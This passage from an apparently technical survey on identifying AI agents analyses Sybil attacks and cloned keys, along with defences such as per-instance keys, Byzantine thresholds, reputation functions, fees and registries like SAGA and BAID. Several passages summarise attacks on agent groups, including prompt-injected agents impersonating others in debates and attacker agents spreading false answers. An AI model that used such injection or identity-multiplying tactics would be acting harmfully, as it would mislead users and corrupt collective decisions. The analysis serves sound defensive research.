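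Austgen and colleagues also tested this on a real credential. The company Flashbots had given its employees "soulbound" tokens, which are meant to stay with one person permanently, and it agreed to issue one to an encumbered account. The researchers could then have sold access to the token, but they passed the key to a real employee instead. A registry that assumes an agent's key stays with the owner who registered it is vulnerable to the same trick.

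Kelkar and colleagues propose a countermeasure called a proof of complete knowledge. An ordinary proof of knowledge shows only that the prover can compute with the secret key, which a user and a trusted execution environment (TEE) could do together without the user knowing the key. A proof of complete knowledge requires the prover to pass the key, or enough information to reconstruct it, through hardware whose input the prover can read. In one version, a program in a TEE confirms that it received the key in readable form. The other sets a puzzle with a time limit so tight that the prover needs a cryptocurrency mining chip, which accepts only unencrypted input.

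The input to the puzzle consists of answers to challenges about the key. In Schnorr's protocol, for example, the prover picks a secret random number *t* and answers a challenge *c* with *s* = *t* + *c* · *sk*. Solving the puzzle almost certainly requires answering two different challenges, *c* and *c*′, with the same *t*. Anyone who sees both answers can compute

*sk* = (*s* − *s*′) / (*c* − *c*′)

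The proof uses arithmetic modulo a large prime and reveals the key to whoever operates the chip. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) noted that a correctly built encumbered wallet can never give such a proof, because exposing the key even once would end the wallet's guarantees. It suggested that the secure hardware in phones might soon make the proofs practical.

Proofs of complete knowledge should make it harder to rent out a key, but they don't restore attribution to one instance. That would require showing that the key has only one holder. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that a proof guarantees only that "some entity" has the full key, and whoever can read a key can also copy it. The proofs also conflict with a common defence against cloning, which is to lock the key in a chip that never releases it, because such a key could not pass the test. A registry therefore has to decide whether copied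 keys or rented ones are the greater risk.

### A separate key for each instance

An honest operator can avoid much of this problem by giving every instance its own key. Each instance generates a key pair when it starts, and the operator's identity service issues a certificate that names both the agent and the instance and expires after, say, an hour. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, the most mature option. A SPIFFE service checks properties of a process before issuing it a short-lived certificate, so an operator can tell thousands of instances apart without enrolling each one by hand. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right.

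If Alice had used separate keys, Carol's order would be signed with the laptop's key, so it must have come from the laptop or something copied from it, not the phone. Alice could revoke that one key and keep using her phone. Mallory's copy would also need a new certificate within the hour. If the service required only a signature with the old key, the copy could renew as easily as the original and would then have its own approved key. If the service also checked which machine sent the request, the copy on the server could not renew, although Mallory could still operate the infected laptop remotely.

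Proof-of-possession tokens apply a similar idea to access tokens, which normally work for anyone who has them. The best-known scheme is DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023 as an extension to the authorisation standard OAuth. It ties each token to a key pair. With every request, the client signs a short statement containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The server checks the signature against the key named in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot use it, but a clone can because it shares the private key, as with SAGA's tokens.

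DPoP is also weak evidence of what an agent did. The signed statement doesn't cover the body of the request, so it could show that a holder of the laptop's key contacted Carol's booking page at 14:05 on Wednesday, but not that the holder ordered a $12,000 hall. Someone with brief access to the key could also sign statements for later use, unless the server requires each one to include a fresh number that it supplies.

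Neither method stops a key holder who wants to share. Mallory can register one instance, then either give its key to ten programs or let them all request signatures from it. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without tying it to hardware. Separate keys help an operator, or a court that trusts her records, find out which of her copies went wrong. But if the operator is the suspect, the instance's name is only her own claim about which copy acted.

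Even correct attribution to an instance may not identify the culprit. Otsuka and colleagues note that a SPIFFE certificate authenticates a process but doesn't guarantee what it will do next. If someone tricked the laptop's agent into booking the hall by planting instructions in a web page, the agent's certificate would have been valid throughout.

Finer attribution can also reduce users' privacy somewhat. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that participants at a recent IETF meeting discussed how OAuth has blurred the distinction between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running instance. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but worries that services could use the identifiers to connect a person's activities in different parts of life, such as a medical condition and a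 job search. Keys that change every hour are harder to track than permanent ones, but this advantage disappears if every certificate also contains the name alice-calendar. A service that only needs to know whether a request is authorised could accept certificates without the name, but Carol needs it to know whom to bill.

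## What extra identities gain, and why open systems cannot limit them

Even if every instance has its own key, Bob doesn't know how many people hold the keys, which matters when someone counts votes.

Suppose eleven people each have one agent on a forum that awards $1,000 a month to a local restaurant by majority vote. Ten of the agents vote for a noodle bar. Mallory's agent votes for her own café, which loses 10 to 1. The next month she registers ten more agents, and the café wins 11 to 10. Her share of the vote has risen from 9% to 52%, although there are still only eleven people.

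She often needs fewer names. If the honest agents split 6 to 4 between the noodle bar and the café, three names are enough for her to win 7 to 6.

*Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger hypothetical case in which an attacker uses forged "agent cards" (files that describe an agent and its abilities) to register thousands of agents with a coordinating server, and these outvote the real agents. On a forum like Moltbook, the attacker wouldn't need to forge anything.

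### When a third is too many

Some systems have a harder task than counting ballots. The computers that keep copies of a shared ledger must all settle on the same entries, even if some of them lie, stay silent or tell different computers different things. This is the problem of Byzantine agreement. The standard protocols require

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

where *n* is the number of members and *f* is the largest number that may be faulty.

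The condition follows from how long a member can afford to wait. The *f* faulty members may never reply, so each honest member has to decide after hearing from *n* − *f*. Any two groups of that size have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. If all the common members were faulty, they could tell the two groups different things, and two honest members could reach different decisions. At least one common member must therefore be honest, which requires *n* − 2*f* > *f*. (Signatures can relax the condition, but only if every message arrives by a known deadline.)

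With ten honest agents and *m* names for Mallory, *n* is 10 + *m* and *f* is *m*. The condition holds up to *m* = 4. With a fifth name, there are 15 members and the protocol needs 16. So Mallory can threaten agreement with five names, which is half the number of honest agents and fewer than she needed to win the unanimous vote.

When anyone can create identities without limit, the arithmetic is still correct, but its premise fails because nothing keeps the number of faulty members to *f*. Engineers choose *f* by estimating how many machines might fail or fall to an attacker at once, and they add members if the group is too small to tolerate that many. This works if the failures are largely independent. But an operator who can register any number of members can exceed whatever *f* the engineers choose and match every honest member they add.

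### Reputation and copied ratings

A forum could give less weight to agents with no track record. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes this for knowledge bases that agents maintain together. Every new identity starts with a minimum weight *w*, so *m* new names add at most *m* · *w* to any vote. If *w* is a tenth of a full vote, Mallory needs more than 100 new names to outvote ten established agents. But nothing in the formula limits *m*, and the paper concedes that an adversary can create thousands of agents at almost no cost. A name can earn more weight only through contributions that pass review, and Mallory has to do that work separately for each name. This requirement is a better obstacle than the low starting weight, though language models have also made passable contributions easier to produce.

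A more ambitious approach is to calculate reputations so that extra names never help. Researchers usually represent the ratings as a "trust graph", in which each agent is a point and each rating is an arrow with a number on it. A reputation function turns the graph into scores. As Jonathan Traupman explains, such a function is symmetric if relabelling the points doesn't change the scores, so that only the pattern of ratings counts. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, is symmetric.

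*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, except useless ones that give everybody the same score. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) sketches the proof, which relies on copying the graph of ratings. Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol and Mallory have rated one another and Carol has the highest score. Mallory creates Alice′, Bob′ and Carol′ and has them rate one another as the originals did, so Alice′ gives Carol′ the rating that Alice gave Carol. Each copy also rates Mallory as its original did, and Mallory rates each copy as she rated its original.

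The graph now has two identical halves that meet at Mallory. Swapping each honest agent with its copy leaves the pattern unchanged, so a symmetric function must give Carol′ the same score as Carol. Mallory now controls an identity that ranks as high as the best honest agent, although no honest agent has rated it. She needs to know the ratings to copy them, but many reputation systems publish them.

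A system can escape the theorem only by treating some points as special. EigenTrust, designed for file-sharing networks, gives extra weight to a few agents that everyone trusts from the start. Mallory can create agents with the same ratings, but they don't get the extra weight. Tang finds this unsatisfying because somebody has to choose the trusted agents and make sure none is malicious.

Alternatively, each agent can calculate scores from its own position in the graph. In a maximum-flow system, Bob's agent treats ratings as pipes of different widths, and Carol's score is the largest flow they can carry from Bob to Carol. If the honest agents' ratings of Mallory add up to 3, none of the names behind her can score more than 3, since any flow to them passes through her. In a shortest-path system, the score depends on the number of steps from Bob, and Mallory's extra names are always further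 away than she is.

These systems stop Mallory from improving her best score, but a thousand of her names could still score 3 each, so Bob would be wrong to add up their opinions. They also take more resources to run. Tang notes that a global system stores one score per agent, while a personal system may need one for every pair, or a trillion scores for a million agents. Bob and Carol may also reasonably disagree about whom to trust, so a forum can't use personal scores for a single public ranking.

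When new names are easy to create, people can also use them to escape a bad reputation. Tang cites a field experiment on eBay in which an established seller earned 8.1% more under its usual name than under new ones. A dishonest seller who loses more than that because of a bad record would do better to start again under a new name.

### Experiments on groups of agents

Agents that use language models read one another's arguments as well as counting votes, so a false identity might influence them before any vote. Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-Spear*, tested this on "multi-agent debate", in which agents answer a question, read the other answers and revise their own. Their attack combined a compromised agent with false identities. They planted instructions in data that one of four agents read, and that agent then presented wrong answers in a format that made two more agents appear to have spoken.

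In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and the attacker controlled none, one or three of them. Huang and colleagues call the attacker's agents Sybils, although three compromised members could have behaved the same way. The experiment shows what false identities can do after a system has admitted them, but it does not test whether they could get in.

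Two other experiments included compromised members but no extra identities. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked eight honest agents to agree on a number while other agents, which could not forge identities, tried to stop them. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups with malicious members on school mathematics problems and other tasks.

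| Experiment | Group size | Attacker's agents | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Du, mathematics | 4 | 1, imitating 2 more | 100% correct | 26.67% correct |
| Cui and Du, logic | 4 | 1, imitating 2 more | 86.67% correct | 46.67% correct |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 0.6% of honest agents hold the false answer | 44.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | 3 | 0.6% of honest agents hold the false answer | 60.5% |
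| Berdoz and colleagues | 9 to 12 | 1 to 4 | Agreement often fails | Fails more often, mostly through timeouts |
| *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, mathematics | 7 | Up to 6 | Not comparable | Consensus holds in most network layouts |

The mathematics row for Cui and Du covers one of four difficulty levels, and the attack generally did more damage on harder problems. All their percentages in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the test sets were small, but the falls are too large to be chance. The contribution of the extra names is less clear, because the fake agents also claimed very high confidence and exceptional authority. The attack was no weaker when Cui and Du compromised one agent in six instead of one in four.

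The software that runs a debate could prevent this impersonation fairly easily. It can identify which agent sent each message, so it could add the sender's name and remove any fake sender labels from the text. The compromised agent could still argue for the wrong answer, but only as one participant.

A single attacker may be enough, however. In Huang and colleagues' results, the first attacking agent raised the share of honest agents holding the false answer by 44 percentage points, and the next two together added only 16. The attacker's share of the messages also made little difference. When a single attacker was paired with one honest agent and wrote half of the messages, the honest agent ended up with the false answer 45.6% of the time. In the group of ten, where the attacker wrote a tenth of the messages, the figure was 39.3% on the same questions, and the difference was not statistically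 significant. Limiting Mallory to one name would therefore help these groups much less than it would help the restaurant vote. The honest agents were not warned of an attacker or told to check facts, so a more suspicious group might do better.

Most of the damage would also have been invisible to a moderator reading the transcript. After each round, Huang and colleagues privately asked every honest agent for its answer. With three attackers present, honest agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of their turns after the attack began, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%.

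The experiment by Berdoz and colleagues shows that meeting the Byzantine condition doesn't protect a group of agents that only talk to each other. Eleven agents with three malicious members satisfy the condition, which requires at least ten. But it guarantees only that a suitable protocol exists, and a conversation between language models isn't one. Even with no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Just mentioning that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Malicious agents mostly prevented the group from finishing and rarely got it to accept an invalid result.

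*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* seems to show the opposite, since its groups kept consensus on school mathematics with six malicious members out of seven. The result is consistent with the Byzantine condition, which has to hold even when nobody can check the answers. An agent that can solve the problem itself has less reason to change its answer, however many others disagree. Cui and Du's agents also faced mathematics problems, but with much larger numbers, and most of them ran on an older type of model. Their reasoning models relied more on their own first answers and resisted the attack better. Extra identities seem likely to matter most where agents can't check a claim, such as one about a restaurant's quality.

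Honest copies can cause a similar error. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a small language model estimate the revenue of invented companies from short documents, then combined the estimates as if they were independent. A range meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time did so 94% of the time with one report per company, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same document. Because the repeated readings made similar mistakes, averaging 32 of them reduced the variance of the error only from 9,177 to 7,510, about as much as 1.2 independent reports would have.

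When Bara used 16 reports from 16 separate sources, the problem disappeared. But software that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations could not reliably tell the two cases apart. Changing the wording raised the number of groups it found by 1.425 on average, while using four sources instead of one raised it by only 0.04. So Bob can't rely on different wording to show that reviews come from different witnesses.

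### Testing newcomers without an authority

An open system might try to test whether each new name has a separate machine behind it. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how little such tests can achieve. The paper distinguishes identities from the "entities" behind them, which here are machines. A correct entity follows the rules and presents one identity, while a faulty one may do anything within its resources. The paper assumes that entities have public-key cryptography and can broadcast messages to everyone over a network that always delivers them. Real networks are less reliable, so these assumptions make the negative results stronger.

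With no trusted authority, Bob's agent can accept a name only after testing it directly or on the word of names it has already accepted. A direct test has to demand something that two machines can do and one can't. For example, Bob's agent can send each name its own random value *y* and ask for *x* and *z* such that the last *b* bits of

*H*(*x*, *y*, *z*)

are all zero, where *H* is a hash function. The only known way to solve this with a good hash function is trial and error, which takes about 2ᵇ attempts on average. With *b* = 20, that is roughly a million. Checking a solution takes one. Bob's agent could instead test storage, by asking each name to keep a large file of random data, or communication, by accepting only replies that arrive within a short period.

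Douceur's first lemma concerns unequal machines. If Mallory's machine has *ρ* times the resources of the weakest machine that must be able to pass, she can present at least

*g* = ⌊*ρ*⌋

identities, where the brackets mean rounding down. If an ordinary phone has to pass and Mallory's server is 50.7 times as fast, she gets 50 names. The best tests hold her to that number, so they limit her only in proportion to her resources. For hash puzzles that isn't much of a limit, since specialised chips can compute hashes millions of times faster than a phone.

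The second lemma is that even this limit disappears unless all the tests run at the same time. Suppose a test occupies a phone for ten seconds and Bob's agent tests newcomers as they arrive. Mallory's phone can pass, free its processor and return under another name, which gives her 8,640 names a day. Storage tests are a partial exception, because Bob's agent can keep asking for random extracts from the stored data, but then honest agents must give up most of their disk space for as long as they are members.

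Bob's agent might reduce the work by accepting any name that *q* accepted names vouch for. By the third lemma, a set *F* of faulty machines can then introduce unlimited names if it has at least *q* members, or if its combined resources at least equal those of *q* + |*F*| of the weakest machines, where |*F*| is the number of machines in *F*. If *q* = 5, five colluders are enough. Two colluders are enough if their combined resources equal those of seven of the weakest machines. For example, if their machines are 4.5 and 2.5 times as strong as the weakest, they can pass direct tests under 4 + 2 = 6 names, one more than they need. Those names can vouch for a thousand others that have never passed any test.

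Vouching can fail even if all the vouchers are honest. Suppose 100 honest agents test newcomers whenever it suits them, and Bob's agent still requires five vouchers. Mallory has only a phone, which can pass as one machine at a time. She presents one name to the first five agents, a second name to the next five, and so on. By the fourth lemma she gets

*g* = ⌊100 / 5⌋ = 20

names, each with five honest vouchers. Requiring 50 vouchers would reduce this to two names, but every honest newcomer would then have to pass 50 tests. The other remedy is for all 100 agents to run their tests at the same time. A newcomer can answer them all with one computation, because Douceur's puzzles can be combined. If someone uses one combined solution for several names, the tester can see that the solutions match.

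Douceur also works out what this does to a system's fault tolerance. If a system can tolerate a fraction *φ* of faulty identities, and each faulty machine can present *g* of them, it can tolerate only about *φ*/*g* faulty machines. For a limit of one third and five names each, that is one machine in fifteen. (The exact threshold in this case is nearly one in eleven, since the false names also increase the total. This matches the earlier example, where one attacker with five names was too many for ten honest agents.)

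For these tests to work, all machines would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test all newcomers simultaneously, and there would have to be more vouchers than faulty machines. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system and concludes that such a system needs an authority to certify identities.

If malware has spread Mallory's agent to 50 laptops, the agent can pass 50 simultaneous tests because it really has 50 machines. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that requiring network addresses from different places also doesn't discourage an attacker with a network of hijacked computers. It reports that some researchers still recommend resource tests as a minimal defence, to discourage attacks rather than prevent them. That may be enough where a few false names do little harm.

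### Putting a price on each name

A system can also accept that Mallory is able to get many names and try to make them unprofitable. Suppose each name costs *c* and *m* names bring her a gain of *G*(*m*). The fee deters her if

*c* · *m* > *G*(*m*)

for every number of names she might try. (A less selfish attacker, who wants to do damage and doesn't mind losing money, might pay anyway.)

In the restaurant vote, Mallory can win $1,000 with eleven names, so the fee must exceed $90.91 a name to make the attack unprofitable. But in the month when the honest vote splits 6 to 4, she needs only three names, and the fee would have to exceed $333.33. If one payment covers a year of monthly votes, she could win $12,000 with eleven names, and the fee would have to exceed $1,090.91. Charging for each vote avoids that last problem, but the ten honest agents would still have to pay as much per name as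 Mallory, with no prize to win.

Fees suit some purposes better than others. If a service gives each new account $5 of free computing, any fee above $5 makes extra accounts unprofitable, however many Mallory opens. But it also makes a first account unprofitable for everyone else, so the allowance is no longer free. A fee can work well if a name is useful to honest agents for years but to an attacker only briefly.

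Proof of work requires computation instead of a fee. It needs no bank or personal details, and it can use Douceur's puzzles without the deadline. But puzzles easy enough for ordinary users are too easy to deter attackers. Suppose Mallory can rent a processor for five cents an hour. If each name takes an hour of work, eleven names cost her 55 cents. To raise the cost of one name to $91, the puzzle would have to take 1,820 hours, or about 76 days, and longer on a slower phone. Mallory could pay less by using a specialised chip, or nothing by using hijacked laptops.

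A deposit treats honest agents better because they eventually get it back. Suppose each name requires a deposit *D*, the forum confiscates it with probability *p* if the name is fake, and the interest lost in the meantime is a fraction *r* of the deposit. A fake name then costs Mallory an average of

*D*(*p* + *r*)

while an honest one costs only *D* · *r*, if the forum never accuses an innocent agent. With a 20% chance of detection and 1% lost interest, the deposit has to be about $433 to have the same effect as the $91 fee. An honest agent would lose $4.33. But someone has to be able to recognise fake names, and if nobody can, *p* is zero and Mallory loses only $4.33 per name as well. Even a refundable deposit of $433 would exclude many people who could afford the interest but don't have the money to set aside.

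### Counting money instead of names

Stake removes the advantage of extra names by ignoring how many there are. Each participant locks up some money, and a name's influence is proportional to the amount behind it. If *s* dollars bring influence *a* · *s*, where *a* is a constant, Mallory can divide her money among *m* names and still have

*a* · *s*₁ + *a* · *s*₂ + … + *a* · *s*ₘ = *a* · *S*

where *S* is her total. With $1,100 under one name or $100 under each of eleven, she has the same influence. Bitcoin does something similar with computing power, so a miner who splits one machine's work among ten names gains nothing. The Byzantine condition also has a usable premise again, because *f* can refer to a share of the money, which Mallory can't increase by registering more agents.

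Mallory can still increase her influence by staking more money. If the ten honest owners stake $100 each, she can outvote them all under her own name by staking $1,100. A system that pays rewards in proportion to stake also gives the largest rewards to those who already have the most. Someone who steals or borrows the money gains the same influence as someone who earned it.

Giving large holdings less than proportional influence, to limit the rich, brings back the Sybil attack. Suppose influence is the square root of the stake. If Mallory holds her $1,100 under one name, she has an influence of about 33. The ten honest agents, with $100 each, have an influence of 10 apiece and outvote her with a total of 100. But if she divides her money equally among eleven names, each also has an influence of 10, and she wins 110 to 100. A cap on each name's influence has the same weakness. To limit the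 rich without rewarding those who split their money, a system has to identify which names belong to the same person.

Stake is also a poor measure of some things people want to count. It may be reasonable for those with the most money at risk to decide how a payment network runs. But for the restaurant prize, the forum wanted to know how many people preferred the noodle bar, and the size of Mallory's stake doesn't measure that.

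## Certified identities: what a registry can guarantee

Douceur concluded that a large system needs an authority to certify identities, and SAGA and MAGIQ each have one. Their registries admit an agent only if its owner has an account, which they open only after an outside service has checked the owner. Mallory's options depend on what these checks cover.

### How SAGA registers an agent

Alice registers herself before she registers any agents. She chooses a passphrase and uses her email address as her identifier, and her computer generates a signing key pair. A certificate authority certifies that the public key belongs to alice@domain.com. Alice then sends the registry her address, passphrase and certificate over an encrypted connection.

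The registry asks an external identity service to confirm who the user is and that she is human. Syros and colleagues suggest OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one site with their account at another. If the check succeeds and the address is new to the registry, it opens an account and stores her certificate and a hash of her passphrase.

Registering her calendar agent takes six more steps:

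1. Alice's computer names the agent by adding a label to her identifier, as in "alice@domain.com:calendar". It records the device's name, network address and port.
2. It generates the agent's keys. One pair is for encrypted connections, and the certificate authority certifies it. Another is for access control. There is also a batch of one-time keys, which other agents will need to make contact.
3. It signs each one-time key. It also signs a statement that links the agent to its device, using Alice's secret key *sk*₁:

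   *s*₁ = Sign(*sk*₁; name, device, address, port, agent's public keys, registry's public key)

4. It logs in to the registry with her passphrase and submits everything except the secret keys, together with her rules on who may contact the agent.
5. The registry verifies the certificate and signatures. It also checks that no other agent has the same name, or the same combination of device, address and port.
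6. The registry stores the record and countersigns it with its own key *sk*₂:

   *s*₂ = Sign(*sk*₂; name, certificate, device, address, port, access key, *s*₁)

Alice's agent presents *s*₂ when it asks Bob's agent for access. Bob's agent can then verify that the registry accepted this name with these keys. In one SAGA test, an adversary presented another agent's countersignature, and the recipient rejected it because it didn't match the adversary's own details.

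Alice chooses the device's name, and the secret keys are ordinary data that can be copied. Her signature proves that she approved this description of a device, but not that the keys are on that device or only there.

Each record lists one device and each name must be unique, so Alice needs separate names for the calendar agents on her phone and her laptop. This makes the agents easier to tell apart, but an honest owner with several devices needs several identities.

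### What MAGIQ changes

MAGIQ keeps most of this sequence but uses hash-based signatures. The certificate authority certifies only the agent's key for encrypted connections, and Alice certifies the agent's identity key. Registration takes 36 seconds on her computer, most of it spent preparing XMSS keys. The registry's work per agent falls from 213 milliseconds to 5.4 milliseconds.

The registry authorises each session, replacing SAGA's one-time keys. Owners can also restrict whom their agents contact, whereas SAGA's rules cover only incoming requests.

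Neither registry itself checks whether an owner is human. SAGA assumes that the external identity service does so reliably, and MAGIQ assumes that the certificate authority can distinguish humans from bots. These are strong assumptions if the check is an OpenID Connect login, which shows that somebody controls an account with another company. The login shows that the person is human, or has no other accounts, only if that company has checked.

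Both systems also assume that attackers can't take over honest owners' accounts. SAGA allows for dishonest owners who register malicious agents under their own names. In MAGIQ, Avizheh and colleagues treat all owners as trusted, and their registration proof covers only an honest owner dealing with an honest registry. The proof therefore offers no guarantee against Mallory when she registers agents she owns.

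### Does registration prevent Sybil attacks?

Syros and colleagues claim that registration prevents Sybil attacks. This is largely right if an agent tries to register its own copies, but not if a person registers them.

The human check that stops a copy happens only when someone opens an owner account. After that, any program with Alice's passphrase and signing key can register agents without a human present. If she keeps both on the laptop that Mallory's malware controls, the malware can register any number of agents in her name. To prevent this, the registry could require Alice to approve each new agent on a separate device.

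Mallory can also register agents openly under her own account. The rule on unique names doesn't limit her, and the rule on device, address and port barely does, because one network address has 65,535 usable ports. At 213 milliseconds per registration, the registry could admit an agent for every port in about four hours.

The registry could respond by limiting each owner to *K* agents. Alternatively, services could count owners instead of agents, which is easy in SAGA because every agent's name begins with its owner's identifier. In the restaurant vote, a limit of five agents would still give Mallory five votes while everyone else has one, so she would win whenever the ten honest agents split 6 to 4. If the forum counted owners, she would have one vote. Limits are also awkward for a company with good reasons to run hundreds of agents. A limit may still help protect the registry from floods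 of registrations, but counting owners is better for votes and free allowances.

Counting owners works only if each person has one account. SAGA checks that an email address is new, but Mallory can have many addresses. If she obtains *A* owner accounts, and each can register up to *K* agents, the most names she can have is

*m* = *A* · *K*

Suppose the attacker can buy accounts that have passed the identity check for $20 each. She needs eleven names to outvote ten honest agents. With a limit of five agents per owner, that takes three accounts, or $60. If the forum instead gives each owner one vote, she needs eleven accounts, or $220, which is still much less than the $1,000 prize. Neither rule limits each person to one account, and enforcing that limit requires proof that the owners are distinct people.

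Even with that rule, Mallory could pay ten people to open accounts and give her the keys. All ten would be real and distinct, so even a perfect identity check would accept them. The registry could discourage this by making owners liable for what their agents do, but it couldn't detect the arrangement at registration.

### Can a copy connect from a different address?

SAGA's record for Alice's agent contains her laptop's address and signatures from both Alice and the registry. These don't stop a copy on Mallory's server from using the record.

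To contact Bob's agent, the copy first asks the registry for one of Bob's one-time keys. The registry checks that Bob's rules allow the contact and that the caller hasn't used up its quota of keys. The copy then opens an encrypted connection to Bob's agent, and both sides present their certificates. Bob's agent verifies the countersignature on the caller's record, including the address in it. But no step in the protocol compares that address with the one the connection comes from. The copy has the right keys, so Bob's agent accepts it. MAGIQ's steps don't include a comparison of the two addresses either.

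The registered address matters only for incoming calls, which Mallory would have to redirect.

Bob's agent could compare the two addresses itself. This would stop a thief who had copied the keys but no longer had access to the laptop. It wouldn't stop a copy that ran on the laptop or relayed messages through it. The check would also inconvenience honest owners, because a phone's address changes as it moves between networks, and each change would need new signatures from Alice and the registry. Tying the key to the device requires hardware that never releases the key.

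### Other ways to certify an agent

Several other designs certify different things about an agent, and most keep their records on a blockchain. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called BAID, in which an approved institution checks the owner's identity. The owner then registers without giving a name by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The agent's identifier includes a hash of its program.

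*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent issuers certify an agent's origin, model, tools, test results and legal compliance. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) presents the ABCD framework, which combines an algorithmic fingerprint, a behavioural fingerprint, a cryptographic key and a delegation of authority from the owner.

Two further designs mainly address how agents find and assess one another. In Google's A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol, each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do. ERC-8004 is a design for an Ethereum registry where agents can submit verifiable proofs of their work.

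| Design | Who certifies | What they certify | Cost of one more agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Certificate authority, owner and registry | Owner's account; agent's name, keys and address | 0.2 seconds of computing |
| MAGIQ | Certificate authority, owner and registry | As in SAGA, with hash-based signatures | 36 seconds of computing |
| BAID | Approved institution for the owner; blockchain for the agent | Owner's identity check; agent's program and settings | About $7.73 |
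| AgentDID | Independent issuers | Origin, model, tools, test results, compliance | About $0.88, plus the issuers' checks |
| ABCD | Owner and outside auditors | Model, behaviour and delegated authority | A blockchain fee |
| A2A | The agent's operator | The operator's own description of the agent | Publishing another card |
| ERC-8004 | Blockchain registry | Registration and proofs of work done | A blockchain fee |

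Xu and colleagues calculated the 88 cents from average Ethereum prices over the year to November 2025. The BAID figure comes from applying the same prices to the fees Lin and colleagues measured. A new BAID owner would pay about $5.95 more.

Certifying an agent's properties does little against copies because copies have the same properties. In AgentDID, the issuer sends the agent a new prompt and looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern in the answer that identifies the model. The issuer then tests the agent's tools and runs benchmarks. If Mallory submits fifty copies of one agent, all fifty should pass, and their certificates will all be accurate. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that a hash of the model can't distinguish agents from the same release. Their behavioural fingerprint might catch a copy that runs on a slow machine. In their example, the system raises an alarm if response times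 differ from an average of 200 milliseconds by more than 45. Mallory could avoid this by renting a faster machine.

A2A cards provide less assurance because operators write their own. A signature on a card shows that nobody has changed it since the operator signed it, but not that the description is true. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent operating under a single name could use its card to win most of the available tasks without faking its identity.

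BAID comes closest to certifying the owner. Its public record lists all of an owner's agents, so services could count by owner, but Lin and colleagues don't limit the list's length. They suggest an owner might prove, for example, that they are at least 18, are not under sanctions and have an unexpired credential, but someone who registered ten times could prove all three each time.

BAID also tries to ensure that only its owner can start an agent. The agent converts a camera image of the operator's face into a list of 128 numbers, *v*₁, and compares it with a list *v*₂ stored in its settings. It then proves that

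(*v*₁ · *v*₂) / (‖*v*₁‖ ‖*v*₂‖) ≥ *τ*

without revealing either list. The left side measures how similar the lists are, with a maximum of 1, and *τ* is the threshold for a match. But the formula doesn't establish that *v*₁ came from a camera. A thief who copied the agent's settings would have *v*₂, and could apparently submit it as both lists for a perfect match. The proofs are also slow. On an ordinary computer, the face check took 15 seconds, the check of the settings 31 seconds, and each turn of the conversation about 40 seconds.

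ERC-8004 has no comparable check on owners. Lin and colleagues object that the standard shows an agent is a valid participant without tying the agent to a person liable for its actions. If Mallory ran fifty agents that all did real work, each could build a good record.

In a theorem titled "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", Ramil and colleagues prove that anyone without an agent's private key has only a negligible chance of passing as that agent. They concede in a remark that creating many valid identities is a separate problem. The theorem doesn't cover either of Mallory's main options, because she has the private key when she runs a copy of Alice's agent, and she isn't impersonating anyone when she registers fifty agents of her own. The framework also defines humans and AI agents as non-overlapping sets, but this definition doesn't help software decide whether a new account belongs to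 a human or an agent.

Ramil and colleagues rely on blockchain fees to prevent mass registration. They expect the fees to be too high for attackers but don't say how high they would be. This is hard to reconcile with their attacker model, in which adversaries can register identities "at negligible cost". At AgentDID's 88 cents per identity, the eleven names for the restaurant vote would cost less than $10. In BAID, one owner account with eleven agents would cost about $91. Both are far below the $1,000 prize. If the forum counted owners, Mallory would need eleven BAID accounts with one agent each, which would cost about $150 in total. Passing the institution's identity check eleven times would probably be a greater obstacle than the fees.

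### Where the standards stand

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidance documents relevant to agent identity and found that none covered an agent's identity from registration to retirement. The only entry they rated as ready for use was SPIFFE and related work by the IETF's WIMSE group on identities for running software. They rated A2A as partial because it leaves identity and authorisation to other protocols.

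The IETF's most comprehensive proposal at that point was AIMS, the AI Identity Management System. Otsuka and colleagues described it as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that by December it was a draft of the WIMSE working group. Flanagan also describes two independent proposals for authorising agents, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth.

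The OAuth working group met online several times in September to discuss whether its old assumptions still hold for agents that act with little human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard.

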